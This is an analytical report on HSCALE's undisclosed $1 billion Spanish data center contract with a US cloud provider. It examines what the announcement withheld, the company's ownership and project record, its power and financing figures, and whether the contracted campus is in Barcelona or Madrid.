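# HSCALE's $1 billion data center contract in Spain

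## What HSCALE announced and what it withheld

HSCALE develops very large data centers in Europe. Its owners are Bain Capital, a US investment firm, and Aquila Group of Hamburg. On 9 September 2026 HSCALE announced a long-term agreement with a US cloud provider (a company that rents out computing and storage over the internet) for a campus under construction in Spain. It valued the contract at more than $1 billion, and said the project would take about $1 billion to build and the first capacity would be ready for the customer in 2027. It did not name the customer or say where in Spain the campus is.

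HSCALE gives few specifics beyond those figures. It describes the campus as "already well progressed" and as one of the largest data centers under construction in Spain, but doesn't give a size, so the ranking can't be checked. It places the site in "a strategic metropolitan area within the Iberian Peninsula" and, a few lines later, in one of Europe's largest metropolitan markets. A fairly safe deduction is that this means Madrid or Barcelona, which both appear in the release's list of markets. The only other Spanish city known to have been in HSCALE's plans is Zaragoza, which Mobile Europe listed in the company's pipeline in 2025, but it is far too small to fit the description.

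The agreement also gives the two companies a framework for further projects in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Such frameworks usually set out how the parties will handle later deals without committing them to any. HSCALE has not given a site, value or date for any further project under this one.

HSCALE describes the customer as "US" only in the headline of its announcement. The text calls it "a significant global cloud provider". HSCALE wrote the headline itself, so there is no particular reason to doubt it, but every later report that the customer is American is based on that headline.

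### How a deal like this works

A hyperscale campus is a group of very large data center buildings that a developer puts up on one site for one or a few big cloud customers, known as hyperscalers. IBM (2024) described an upper tier of three hyperscalers, Amazon Web Services (the largest), Microsoft and Google. The "major US cloud provider" is most likely one of these three, but Oracle also fits the description, and no public evidence favors any of the four.

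These companies build many data centers of their own, but they also rent, as do other large technology companies. Apple, for example, leases some of the data centers it uses, according to IBM. The usual arrangement is a build-to-suit lease. The developer finds the land, secures the grid connection and permits, builds to the customer's needs and keeps ownership. The customer installs its own computers and pays rent for years. Renting spares the customer the search for land and power, which can take longer than construction. Banks will lend to the developer against a long contract with a rich tenant.

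HSCALE's announcement calls the contract a "deal" and an "agreement", never a "lease". The conclusion that it is a lease is inferred from how HSCALE does business elsewhere. The industry directory entry *Hscale* describes the company's model as build-to-suit delivery and wholesale capacity, meaning space rented out in large blocks to a single customer.

The campus was already well progressed when HSCALE announced the contract in September, which is slightly odd for a build-to-suit project. Either the customer was on board long before then, or the campus was not started to its specifications. HSCALE was working on at least one Spanish project more than a year earlier. In 2025 its chief executive, Schiebel, told Mobile Europe that Barcelona was "advanced and due to be delivered in 2026". The company may have begun building at its own risk and found a tenant during construction, leaving the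 tenant to shape the later buildings and the fitting-out of the first. HSCALE has not said which happened.

The announcement gives two figures of about a billion dollars, one for capital expenditure (capex) and one for contract value. Capex is the cost of building and equipping the site, including land, buildings, substations, backup generators and cooling. In a lease, it normally excludes the customer's servers and chips, which can cost more than the site itself. Contract value is the total the customer is expected to pay over the whole term. HSCALE spends the capex over the few years of construction and collects the contract value over a much longer period. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't give HSCALE's profit, and their closeness doesn't mean there is none. The capex may also cover buildings that this customer has not rented, and the contract value may or may not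 include options to extend.

Developers describe the size of a data center by its IT load, the power in megawatts (MW) available to its computers. The whole site draws more power because cooling, power conversion and lighting also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers.

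Take an imaginary campus with an IT load of 50 MW and a PUE of 1.2. With the computers at full load it draws

50 MW × 1.2 = 60 MW

from the grid, and 10 MW of that never reaches a computer. Plenty of Spanish sites do worse. T-Systems, a German IT company, ran its data center at Cerdanyola, outside Barcelona, at 1.35 in the first half of 2026, according to Libre Mercado's *T-Systems mejora la eficiencia de su centro de datos de Cerdanyola* (2026). At that ratio the same 50 MW of computers would need 67.5 MW. PUE is normally an average over a period, too, and cooling works hardest on a hot afternoon, so a developer has to secure a connection with room above the average.

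Grid connections are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts. Some of the current in an alternating-current network does no useful work, but cables and transformers still have to carry it. A connection therefore delivers slightly fewer usable megawatts than its MVA rating. If 95% of the capacity is usable, which is fairly typical, the 60 MW campus needs a connection of about 63 MVA.

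This matters because companies are not always careful about which quantity they announce. In 2025 Schiebel told Mobile Europe that HSCALE's two Milan sites would deliver "over 250MVA of capacity". A year later Alsop (2026), in *HSCALE commits over €2 billion to Milan region*, reported the company's committed power capacity there as 250 MW. Perhaps the plans changed a little, or perhaps somebody swapped the units. Either way, readers can't tell how much of the total is IT load, and in the worked example the gap between IT load and grid connection was more than a quarter.

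HSCALE promises its "first" ready for service (RFS) date in 2027, which implies later ones. The first RFS date is when the developer hands the customer the first working capacity, and it can fall years before the campus is complete. For example, another developer, Pure DC, is building a 70 MW campus at Meco, east of Madrid, in two phases. Pure DC's *Madrid Meco (MAD01)* lists a first phase of 30 MW, which has permits and is under construction, and a second phase of 40 MW, which still needs permits. HSCALE does not say how much capacity its customer will get on the first date, and it could be a single hall.

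### What HSCALE left out

HSCALE deals with the gaps in one sentence near the end of the release: "The counterparty's identity and detailed commercial terms remain confidential." Measured against what an outsider would need in order to judge the deal, the missing items are:

- the customer;
- the site;
- the megawatts, whether of IT load or of grid connection;
- the length of the term;
- the split between capacity the customer has firmly taken and capacity it merely has an option on;
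- the power supply;
- the financing.

Data center companies commonly don't identify their customers, and the contract length, the options and the loan all count as "detailed commercial terms". The site's location and size don't, and HSCALE has disclosed more about both elsewhere. Alsop reported that when HSCALE completed the purchase of its second Milan campus in May 2026, it gave the district (Settimo, northwest of the city), the capacity of 250 MW, an investment of more than €2 billion and ready-for-service dates in 2028. For Meco, Pure DC publishes the town, the floor area, the phases and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.29.

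The difference may be that the Milan announcement concerned a property purchase, while the Spanish one concerns a customer, and cloud companies often prefer not to advertise where their computers are. HSCALE may also have withheld the contract's megawatts to avoid revealing the site, though this too is a deduction. Its website lists only two Spanish campuses, and The Next Web's *A $1bn Spanish data centre deal, with no customer and no address* gives their planned IT loads as 50 MW and 192 MW, which are so far apart that the contract's capacity would have nearly identified the site.

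Of the details HSCALE withheld, the contract's length matters most for interpreting the $1 billion figure. The contract would be worth $100 million a year over 10 years, about $67 million over 15, or $50 million over 20. All three would be "long-term" agreements worth $1 billion, but they would imply very different amounts of data center capacity.

More is public about a data center contract in Texas. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*, a notice from a law firm that worked on the deal, names the landlord, the tenant and the campus, at Barstow. The tenant takes the full 234 MW for an initial term of 10 years, for about $2 billion. The lease is "triple net", which means that the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The same rent would be worth less to the landlord if it had to cover those costs.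 Nobody outside the Spanish deal knows whether its $1 billion includes those costs or the electricity bill.

Counting options can inflate a figure in much the same way. In July 2026 ACS Group (2026), a Spanish construction company, announced a lease near Dallas for about 140 MW of IT load in three buildings, with expansion rights over about 100 MW more in two others. Had ACS reported a single total of 240 MW, the deal would have looked some 70% bigger than the customer's actual commitment. HSCALE gives one number, "over US$1 billion in contract value", and says that it "underpins the expansion and development" of the campus. That wording could equally describe a firm commitment to the whole site or a firm commitment to the first building with rights over the rest. HSCALE also says that the agreement "anchors" the campus, but an anchor tenant in property is a large tenant that makes a project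 viable, often alongside others. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that this customer is taking the whole campus.

HSCALE says little about the campus's power supply. Its chief commercial officer, Paul Berry-Selwood, lists "access to renewable energy" among Spain's attractions, but the company does not name an electricity supplier or a wind or solar farm. It also does not say whether the campus already holds a grid access permit for its full planned size. Such a permit gives the right to draw a stated amount of power at a stated point. The omission is more awkward than it would have been a year earlier, because when HSCALE made its announcement, the Spanish government was consulting on a decree that would tie a data center's grid connection to its use of renewable power. The consultation closed the next day, 10 September.

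HSCALE also refers to its "committed capital" without saying how much of the $1 billion in capital spending its owners are contributing, how much it will borrow, or whether any lender has signed. Construction of the campus is well advanced, so some of the money has evidently been spent. It is unclear whether the rest was secured before the contract or depends on it.

### What reporters were able to add

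Reporters took the contract value, the capex, the 2027 date and the state of construction from HSCALE, and none had a second source for any of them. The Next Web searched most thoroughly, looking for the customer and the site in English, Spanish and Catalan, but found no reporting, company statement, planning document or grid filing that named either. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics also covered the announcement and, according to The Next Web, confirmed that HSCALE had not named the site. The Spanish business press had not covered the deal.

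That last finding is a little surprising for a billion-dollar construction project, but it fits the way HSCALE released the news. The company issued the announcement from London without naming a town or a mayor. It promised "ample job creation" during construction but gave no number. A local newspaper would have had trouble telling that the project was in its area.

The Next Web found that the 2027 date matches neither of the ready-for-service dates that HSCALE's website gave for its two Spanish campuses, a mismatch HSCALE had not mentioned. According to The Next Web, either a page is out of date or HSCALE has rephased one of the campuses around the new contract, but HSCALE has not said which.

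Baxtel, a site that tracks the industry, reports in a short *Data Center News* item that the customer is taking capacity at HSCALE's "data centers in Spain". Taken literally, that would spread the contract over more than one campus. HSCALE itself refers throughout to one campus in one metropolitan area, and its wording should carry more weight than a summary of it. The item's appearance on Baxtel's page of Barcelona news doesn't show that the contracted campus is there, because Baxtel files stories by company and HSCALE has a campus in Barcelona. The same page also lists HSCALE's Milan purchase.

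HSCALE was withholding details before this contract. When Mobile Europe asked in 2025 how its planned capacity was divided among cities, Schiebel replied, "We cannot disclose this information but confirm it is zonal capacity." "Zonal" refers to availability zones, the separate clusters of data centers that a cloud provider runs within a region so that a failure in one does not bring down the others. The buildings in a zone have to be fairly close together, so cloud companies care about particular districts, and a developer with a site in the right one may not want to draw attention to it. HSCALE also mentions Spain's "established availability zones" in the September announcement. This may mean the customer is extending a cloud region it already runs in Spain, but the phrase could as easily be general praise for the market.

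As of 27 October 2026, Baxtel's list had no HSCALE item newer than the September one. Fourteen web searches on 6 December 2026 (eleven in English, two in Spanish and one in Catalan) found no later disclosure of the customer or the site. Because only three were in Spanish or Catalan, the searches could easily have missed a building permit in a town hall's records or a paragraph in a regional paper.

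## HSCALE and its owners

HSCALE's business dates from 2020, when Aquila Group, an investment company known mainly for renewable energy, set up a data center subsidiary called AQ Compute. HSCALE gives 2025 as its founding year. AQ Compute opened its first site in February 2024 at Hønefoss, a town outside Oslo. Lightwave's *AQ Compute announces launch of AI-ready data center, partnership with NexGen Cloud* put the initial capacity at 6 MW. The customer, NexGen Cloud, rents out AI chips over the internet and is far smaller than the hyperscalers.

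On 30 October 2024, Bain Capital and Aquila announced that Bain was buying 80% of AQ Compute and Aquila was keeping the other 20%. The two companies did not publish the price, according to W.Media's *Bain Capital acquires European data centre firm AQ Compute* (2024). They were also vague about future spending. Bain Capital (2024) described a "targeted multi-billion Euro investment volume", and Ashurst, the law firm that advised Aquila, wrote of an "intended" volume of several billion euros. This target is not a commitment, and it may well include borrowed money.

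Roman Rosslenbroich, Aquila's chief executive, came closest to naming a sum when he said Aquila would invest "several hundred-million euros alongside Bain Capital's larger commitment". Bain has not published its own figure. As a rough guess, if "several hundred million" means €300 million and both owners pay in proportion to their stakes, Bain would put in €1.2 billion, for a total of €1.5 billion. HSCALE has since announced more than €2 billion of spending in Milan and about $1 billion (roughly €860 million) in Spain. On these assumptions, it would have to borrow about half the cost of the two projects, which would be ordinary for a property developer.

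Bain relaunched the company as HSCALE in May 2025 under a new chief executive, Oliver Schiebel, who had run the German data center operator Mainova WebHouse. In the launch announcement (Zawya, *Bain Capital unveils hscale and charts a course for rapid expansion*), Bain credits the new management team with delivering 6.85 GW of data center capacity in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia, more than a thousand times what HSCALE operates. The managers did that work for earlier employers, so the figure is some evidence that they know how to build large campuses, but it doesn't measure HSCALE's own record. Bain also doesn't explain how it counted projects that many other people worked on.

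### Hønefoss

The 6 MW building at Hønefoss was still HSCALE's only live data center in May 2026, according to BeBeez's *Bain-backed data center firm Hscale closes acquisition of another site outside Milan* (2026). AQ Compute had planned two more buildings there, with a combined 15 MW of gross power. Data Center Dynamics' *AQ Compute to expand AQ-OSL1 data center in Oslo, Norway* gave their opening date as the first quarter of 2025, but they did not open on time. In May 2025, BeBeez's *Bain Capital launches EMEA hyperscale provider Hscale* (2025) listed a further 12 MW at the site as under construction, which is probably the IT load of the same two buildings.

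HSCALE plans two more campuses in the town, OSL2 and OSL3, and their dates have slipped further. Schiebel said in 2025 that they would be operational in phases from 2026, according to Mobile Europe's *Bain Capital’s hscale secures power and land for pan-European buildout*. The directory entry *Hscale* lists HSCALE's roadmap dates as the second quarter of 2027 for OSL2 and the end of 2028 for OSL3. Baxtel now expects OSL2 in 2028 and OSL3 in 2032.

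According to Baxtel's *Hscale* page for OSL2, the municipality of Ringerike granted the campus a framework permit in April 2026, but the county governor overturned it in September because of quick clay, a soil that can turn liquid when disturbed. Ringerike reissued the permit in October, and a neighbor appealed again. HSCALE has not announced a plot for OSL3, and according to Baxtel's *Hscale* page for that campus, its power depends on a transformer station that Statnett, Norway's grid operator, plans for around 2032. Baxtel is a commercial directory and the only source here for the permit history and the 2032 date. If the date is right, HSCALE's largest Norwegian project, which the directory entry *Hscale Osl3* lists at 120 MW of IT load, is about six years away.

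Norway may tighten its data center rules in the meantime. Lie and Karlsen reported in *Regjeringen vil stramme inn reglene for datasentre i Norge* (2026) that the government was preparing a white paper with stricter requirements for new data centers.

### Milan

The Milan dates have held better, but as of May 2026 HSCALE was still in pre-construction and procurement for both campuses there. BeBeez reports that the first campus, MXP1, will have one 48 MW building, and the second, MXP2, will have three buildings totaling 120 MW. It lists MXP1 as expected in late 2027 and MXP2 in the third quarter of 2028. Alsop reported that HSCALE's announcement gave 2028 for both.

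These plans add up to 168 MW, well short of the 250 MW in HSCALE's announcement. As already suspected, the announced figure is probably in MVA, not MW. Data Center Map's *hscale MXP1* lists a 70 MVA grid connection for the first campus, and Baxtel's *Hscale* page for MXP2 lists 180 MVA for the second. These add up to exactly 250 MVA, so the announced figure was almost certainly never the IT load.

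HSCALE describes the power for both sites as "committed". At MXP1, according to Data Center Map, this means HSCALE has secured an STMG, the Italian grid operator's outline of how it would connect the site, and has applied for the detailed design that comes next. This is progress, but the site is still several steps from a working connection.

Sources disagree on where the two campuses are. HSCALE places both around Settimo, northwest of the city, but Data Center Map lists MXP1 in Arluno, to the west, and Baxtel lists MXP2 in Baruccana, to the north. Either the directories are out of date or HSCALE uses "Settimo" loosely.

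The €2 billion appears to be the total cost of completing every building on both campuses, with most of the money still to be spent. Euronext's *Lombardy sets data centre rules, Italy eyes €22 billion boom* cites an industry source who put the cost of a large Italian data center, without servers, at about €10 million per megawatt. At that rate, 168 MW would cost about €1.7 billion. HSCALE's figure is somewhat higher, and its design, which starts from liquid cooling, may account for some of the difference.

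### Operating capacity, contracted power and pipeline

Measures of HSCALE's size differ widely. In May 2026 it had 6 MW of operating capacity, meaning power that customers could already use. In 2025 Schiebel told Mobile Europe that the company had "circa 700MVA of contracted power". HSCALE puts its pipeline at more than 1,000 MW.

Contracted power is electricity that a grid company has agreed to supply. The agreement may depend on a substation that doesn't exist yet, and the developer still needs permits and a building before anyone can use the power. "Pipeline" is an even looser term for whatever a developer hopes to build, and there is no standard rule for how firm a project must be to count.

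Schiebel did not break down the 700 MVA, but he gave other figures in the same interview that suggest what it includes. He put the Norwegian expansion at 300 MVA and Milan at over 250 MVA, and said that a solar farm near Madrid could serve about 300 MVA more. These add up to about 850 MVA, so the 700 must exclude some of that capacity. If it includes all of the Norwegian expansion, more than 40% of HSCALE's contracted power was in Norway, where the largest campus may have to wait until 2032 for electricity. The Norwegian figure also looks high. According to *Hscale Osl3*, HSCALE has secured enough power around Oslo for up to 150 MW of IT load, which would require about 190 MVA with a PUE of 1.2 and 95% of the connection usable.

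The pipeline figure has hardly changed since Bain first gave it in May 2025. At the time, BeBeez listed planned capacities of 200 MW around Oslo, 165 MW in Milan and 242 MW across the two Spanish campuses, a total of 607 MW. The remaining roughly 400 MW would have had to come from London, Frankfurt and Zaragoza. HSCALE gave no details on any of them, though Schiebel told Mobile Europe that the company had secured land in all seven areas.

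Bain also said at the launch that HSCALE had more than 100 MW under construction. BeBeez could identify only 22 MW of it, 12 MW at Hønefoss and 10 MW in Barcelona. HSCALE may have counted whole campuses where work had begun on one building, but even counting Barcelona's full 50 MW would leave about 40 MW unaccounted for.

### What the owners bring and how Bain gets its money back

Bain provides most of the money and has experience building data centers elsewhere. It developed Bridge Data Centers in Asia and backs DC Blox in the United States. HSCALE is its first data center investment in Europe. Bloomberg's *Bain Capital Is Steering Clear of US Data Center Boom* (2025) reported that Bain was avoiding private equity investments in the American build-out, and that its co-managing partner, David Gross, was sure some of the competing companies would lose. The HSCALE deal is consistent with that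 policy because it is in Europe and Bain classifies it under a different business, Special Situations.

Aquila contributes electricity through its subsidiary Aquila Clean Energy, which develops and runs renewable power plants. Schiebel said HSCALE had exclusive access to the solar farm near Madrid, with a direct connection. This could be valuable where the grid is full, although a data center also needs power at night, when a solar farm produces none. Aquila also supplied the first projects, as AQ Compute already had projects in Barcelona and Milan underway when Bain bought in.

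An investment firm like Bain generally holds a company for a limited number of years and then needs to return its clients' money at a profit. Bain has not published its plan for HSCALE, but firms in this business usually secure land and power, sign a strong tenant, borrow against the lease, and then refinance or sell.

The profit comes from the difference between what a campus costs and what a safe stream of rent is worth. Take an imaginary campus that costs $500 million. The owners put in $150 million and borrow $350 million. A rich tenant signs a long lease that brings in $45 million a year after running costs, or 9% of the building cost. Pension funds and similar investors will accept a lower return on a finished campus, because somebody else has already taken the risk of building it. If they accept 6%, they will pay

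$45 million ÷ 0.06 = $750 million.

After repaying the loan, the owners have $400 million before interest, about 2.7 times what they put in. They can instead keep the campus and refinance. A new loan of $500 million, two-thirds of the campus's new value, would pay off the old one and return their entire $150 million.

The gain depends heavily on the yield buyers will accept. If they want 8% instead of 6%, the campus sells for about $560 million and the gain falls from $250 million to about $60 million. A delay also reduces the gain, because interest builds up while no rent comes in. This is why a developer cares so much about the tenant's credit, and why Bain would want to publicize a contract with a major cloud company even if it can't name the company.

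HSCALE has been willing to take the added risk of advancing projects before signing a customer. Schiebel told Mobile Europe that, because the market required developers to have committed capital, "we will be leaning forward on projects ahead of committing to our customer." This makes it more likely, though far from certain, that HSCALE started the Spanish campus before it had a tenant. If so, the September contract removed the project's largest risk.

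Bain could easily sell its stake in HSCALE before a cloud provider's 10- or 15-year contract in Spain ends. According to BeBeez, Bain was looking to sell ChinData, its Chinese data center company, in May 2025.

### The 2027 date

HSCALE has little track record of its own to support a promise to deliver a large campus in 2027. AQ Compute finished the 6 MW building before Bain arrived, and HSCALE had not opened another by May 2026. The 12 MW extension at the first Hønefoss site is a worrying precedent, because it was under construction in May 2025 and still wasn't live a year later. The troubles at OSL2 and OSL3 are less useful guides to Spain, since they concern a permit and a missing transformer station, and the Spanish campus is already well into construction.

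HSCALE does have experienced managers and a rich majority owner, and a single data hall might be enough to meet the 2027 date. At MXP1, it plans 8 MW data halls and 16 MW phases, with a phase delivered every three to six months. If it builds the same way in Spain, even one hall would have more capacity than everything HSCALE was running in May 2026. A full campus would be harder to finish in 2027. Even if the first 16 MW phase were ready in January, that pace would produce only 32 to 64 MW by the end of the year.

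## Barcelona and Madrid: the two campuses it could be

HSCALE publishes details of two Spanish campuses, BCN1 outside Barcelona and MAD1 outside Madrid, and neither fully matches the September announcement. BCN1 is under construction, but it is small for one of Spain's largest data centers. MAD1 is large enough, but according to its published description, HSCALE is still applying for electricity. Barcelona is the better guess, but this is a deduction from HSCALE's plans and a few public records, none of which links the contract to either place.

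The figures below come from HSCALE's website, as copied in the directory entries for BCN1 and MAD1, both titled *Hscale*. The size of the Barcelona plot comes instead from Data Center Map's *AQ Compute AQ-BCN1*.

| | BCN1 (Barcelona) | MAD1 (Madrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Parc de l'Alba, Cerdanyola del Vallès | Southwest of Madrid, town not given |
| Land | About 43,000 m² | 180,000 m² |
| Buildings | Five, with two floors each, plus a multipurpose building | Four, with two floors each |
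| Planned IT load | 50 MW | 192 MW |
| Power | 80 MVA available | Two applications for 160 MVA each, under way |
| Target PUE | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| First capacity | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2028 |

### Barcelona

HSCALE's predecessor, AQ Compute, announced BCN1 in September 2022 with CBRE, a property services company. Aquila Capital's *AQ Compute and CBRE open green data centre in Barcelona* describes a planned 50 MW data center, ready for operation "by mid/end 2024", although the headline suggests that the building was already finished. The site is in Parc de l'Alba, a science and business park in Cerdanyola del Vallès, about 20 km from Barcelona.

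Aquila bought the land from Cerámicas Catalonia, a building materials distributor, for an undisclosed price. Iberian Lawyer's *RocaJunyent in $300 million investment of Aquila Capital invests* put the planned investment at €300 million for 40 MW. Legaldealmaker attributed the same figures to "market sources", so AQ Compute's own figure of 50 MW is probably more reliable.

A consortium of the Catalan government's land agency and the town council develops Parc de l'Alba and sells plots there. When Panattoni, a US property developer, bought 68,000 square meters for a neighboring data center, the land agency, Institut Català del Sòl (2023), published the price of €30.67 million. There is no reason to expect a similar record for BCN1, because its seller was a private company.

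By the time AQ Compute broke ground in June 2024, the planned campus had grown to 60 MW. *Spain* (Oladimeji, 2024) described two-story buildings of precast concrete, each with 15 MW and room for 400 racks (the cabinets that hold the computers). Four such buildings would total 60 MW. AQ Compute expected to finish the first phase in 2025.

HSCALE has changed its plan for BCN1 again and now plans five buildings and 50 MW, or 10 MW per building if they are all alike. Its BCN1 page also lists "10MW under construction", which is probably one of the five buildings. BeBeez reported that Bain gave the same 10 MW figure in May 2025, so either HSCALE was slow to start a second building or it has not updated the page.

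The grid connection seems to be left over from the larger plan. BCN1 needs about 63 MVA, like the hypothetical 50 MW campus described earlier, but HSCALE has 80 MVA, enough for roughly 63 MW of computers. So the campus could probably return to 60 MW without more grid power, if the buildings had room.

HSCALE advertises power at BCN1 more confidently than at its other sites. In a third-party copy of its home page stored in April 2026, the panel for Barcelona lists 80 MVA of available power, while those for its other three markets, Madrid, Milan and Oslo, list the area of land secured.

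### A license file in Cerdanyola

The best documentary evidence about the Barcelona site is a one-page notice in the province's official gazette (Butlletí Oficial de la Província de Barcelona, 2025). It shows that Conesite Investments SA applied to Cerdanyola's council on 12 April 2023 for an environmental license to run a data center at kilometer 3 of the Sant Cugat road. The application covers "phase 1", which consists of a building called Data 1 and a multipurpose building with offices and parking. The council did not open the file to public comment until the summer of 2025. The notice appeared on 5 August and gave people 30 working days to respond.

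The notice does not mention HSCALE or AQ Compute, and no other document found so far connects either of them to Conesite. The evidence that this is BCN1 is the buildings and the address. HSCALE's design also puts a multipurpose building alongside the data centers. datacenterHawk's *AQ Compute · AQ-BCN1* places the campus on the Carretera Sant Cugat. Data Center Map's *hscale BCN1* places it on the Carretera de Cerdanyola, which is probably the same road under the name used at its other end. Baxtel's *Hscale* page for the campus gives a third address, on Carrer Creu Casas, a street in the park.

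One of the several other companies with data centers or projects in Parc de l'Alba could be behind the application. Global Technical Realty (GTR), a developer backed by the investment firm KKR, is almost certainly not the applicant. A second notice in the Butlletí Oficial de la Província de Barcelona (2025), published that October, shows that GTR's local company applied separately for plots on Carrer Creu Casas i Sicart.

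Panattoni is harder to exclude. Data Center Map lists its buildings less than half a kilometer from BCN1, on what appears to be the same road. The land agency announced Panattoni's purchase on 11 April 2023, the day before Conesite applied. That would be unusually fast for newly bought land, though buyers do prepare applications in advance. The multipurpose building favors BCN1, but the identification is only probable.

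If the file belongs to BCN1, the project was still waiting for a license to operate more than a year after the groundbreaking. This license is separate from permission to build. It is unclear whether the council has granted it since. The application covers only the first data building, so the other four would presumably need their own licenses or an extension of this one.

### Madrid

HSCALE describes MAD1 as southwest of Madrid and close to existing availability zones, but doesn't name a town. Baxtel marks it on a map but doesn't name a town either. Baxtel lists it as about five and a half miles from the data centers in Getafe, south of Madrid, and just over six from one in Boadilla del Monte, to the west, which would put the marker near the southwestern edge of the city itself. Baxtel may have put the marker there only because it had no more exact location.

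A planning file is hard to search for without knowing the town. Some large data centers in the Madrid region go through a special infrastructure plan, which defines what the developer will build and reconciles it with each municipality's planning rules. RH Estudio's *PEI Henares Digital Campus*, for example, summarizes a draft plan for a campus and its associated lines in Torres de la Alameda and Loeches, east of the city. No such plan has turned up for MAD1. One may exist under a subsidiary's name, or the land may already be suitably zoned and not need one.

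MAD1's more serious difficulty is power. One of its two applications is to Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid. HSCALE labels the other "ACE/Clean Energy", presumably Aquila Clean Energy, whose solar farm is supposed to connect directly to the campus. MAD1 would draw about 230 MW with all 192 MW of computers at full load and a PUE of 1.2, which takes a little over 240 MVA. Neither connection could carry that alone. If the second depends on sunshine, at night HSCALE would have only the 160 MVA from Red Eléctrica, enough for about 127 MW of computers, or two-thirds of the campus.

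The 300 MVA that Schiebel mentioned to Mobile Europe when discussing the solar farm may include both connections. His figure of about 700 MVA of contracted power probably excludes Madrid, since Norway, Milan and BCN1 already account for about 630 MVA. Excluding Madrid would be consistent with that campus having no firm power of its own.

Madrid Sur, a planned 160,000-square-meter campus about four miles from Baxtel's marker for MAD1, had made more progress on electricity. Its developers are the data center company Echelon and the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola. DLA Piper (2025) reported that Iberdrola had already secured more than 700 MW of electrical connections, though that may not all be for this campus. Even so, the partners expected Madrid Sur to be operational only "before 2030".

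HSCALE plans to hand over MAD1 in 16 phases of 12 MW, each with two data halls, at intervals of three to six months. If the phases came one after another from the third quarter of 2028, the last would be ready between 2032 and 2036. HSCALE could shorten that by working on several buildings at once, but a customer that signed in 2026 would still wait years for the whole campus.

### Testing the clues

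The strongest evidence for Barcelona is HSCALE's statement that the campus is "already well progressed", because BCN1 is the only one of the two with reported construction. The customer can also easily check a claim about building work, while several of the other clues are little more than vague descriptions. HSCALE could have cleared land or laid foundations at MAD1 without publicizing it, but "well progressed" would be a bold description of a site still waiting for power.

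HSCALE also says the contract underpins the campus's "expansion and development". "Expansion" fits BCN1, where one building is under way and four more are to follow, better than it fits a campus that has not visibly started.

The size claim fits Barcelona badly, because BCN1 isn't the largest data center project in its own park. Panattoni's project there is 88 MW, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it was projected to be the largest in Catalonia. Panattoni's is still larger on a like-for-like basis, but the gap may be narrower than it looks, since the 88 MW seems to be electrical power rather than IT load, and BCN1's connection can deliver about 76 MW.

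The comparison looks worse for BCN1 if only capacity under construction counts. Panattoni's first phase is 42 MW and Pure DC's at Meco is 30 MW, against the 10 MW HSCALE lists at BCN1. HSCALE would have to be counting the whole planned campus, or have started several more buildings without updating its website.

Developers make claims like this rather freely, though. Iron Mountain's *Madrid data center campus* (2026) describes a site with 3 MW in operation and another 20 MW in development, and says the full 79 MW, due in 2030, will "soon" make the campus one of the largest in Europe. Spain's market is also still small enough for 50 MW to stand out. The Next Web put the country's installed capacity at 439 MW at the end of 2025, so BCN1 alone would add more than a tenth. The size claim counts against Barcelona but doesn't rule it out.

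MAD1 would fit the description much better, since its 192 MW is equivalent to over 40% of the capacity Spain had installed. But HSCALE said the campus was "currently under construction", which would be true of MAD1 only if the company had started work there.

The description of the location points mildly toward Madrid. "A strategic metropolitan area" fits either city, but "one of Europe's largest and most strategically important metropolitan markets" fits Madrid better, which The Next Web says ranks fifth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, ahead of Paris. AQ Compute said in its 2022 announcement that it focused on "secondary markets" and gave the Iberian Peninsula as an example, so calling Barcelona one of Europe's largest markets four years later would be a big change. However, that wording would be normal for a press release, and Barcelona is a very large metropolitan area by population.

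HSCALE's reference to Spain's "established availability zones" also points to Madrid, because its description of MAD1 mentions such zones and its description of BCN1 doesn't. In the release, though, the phrase describes Spain as a whole. The technical language doesn't identify the campus either, since HSCALE advertises both sites as ready for liquid cooling.

HSCALE's figure of roughly €860 million is consistent with the cost of all of BCN1 or the early phases of MAD1. DLA Piper (2026) reported that Ark Data Centres was investing more than €600 million in up to 45 MW of IT load elsewhere in Barcelona. At the same cost per megawatt, BCN1 would cost about €670 million and MAD1 about €2.6 billion.

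### Why neither date fits

For the first capacity to arrive in 2027, the Barcelona date on HSCALE's website would have to slip by a few days to a year, or the Madrid date would have to move at least six months earlier.

If the campus is Barcelona, the explanation would be another delay, to 2027. That is the more ordinary explanation, because data centers often run late and BCN1 has done so repeatedly. AQ Compute first promised it for 2024 and then for 2025, and Schiebel later promised it for 2026. In late October 2026, during the quarter when the first capacity was due, Baxtel still listed the campus as under construction.

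The website may be out of date, and there is some evidence that HSCALE is slow to correct it. Schiebel, the chief executive, was already giving 2028 for both Milan campuses in mid-2025, but the April 2026 copy of the home page still had 2027. That may not be an error, because HSCALE may have meant only the first data hall in Milan.

HSCALE may also have changed the order of work at Barcelona to suit the new customer. Schiebel told Mobile Europe that HSCALE designs its sites to the performance specifications of the big cloud companies and keeps a "pivot point" at which it can adapt the design to a particular one. If the customer arrived when the first building was already well advanced, adapting its halls could push the handover from late 2026 into 2027. Alternatively, the first building could open on time for another customer, and the new contract could begin with the second building. Baxtel's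 page lists BCN1 as starting in 2026 and expanding through 2028, which is consistent with this second explanation. In that case, HSCALE's website and its announcement would both be correct, because they refer to different buildings.

The dates are harder to reconcile with Madrid. At Barcelona, the first capacity is due at the end of 2026, according to HSCALE's website, about two and a half years after groundbreaking. At the same pace, MAD1 would have needed to break ground by mid-2025 to open at the end of 2027. An experienced team could build faster, particularly if the customer needed only one 12 MW phase at first. That phase would draw a little over 14 MW, so it could use a much smaller connection than either of the two in the applications, but HSCALE hasn't announced one.

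The campus may also be neither BCN1 nor MAD1. The roadmap in the directory entry *Hscale* lists only those two in Spain, but Schiebel said in 2025 that the company held land in all seven of its target areas and declined to give full details. He put its sites at roughly 50 MW to "300MW or more", so an unpublished one could easily be larger than BCN1. Bain claimed in May 2025 that the company had more than 100 MW under construction, which is more than the published projects account for. A third Spanish campus could therefore satisfy the claims about both size and progress, which neither published campus does comfortably.

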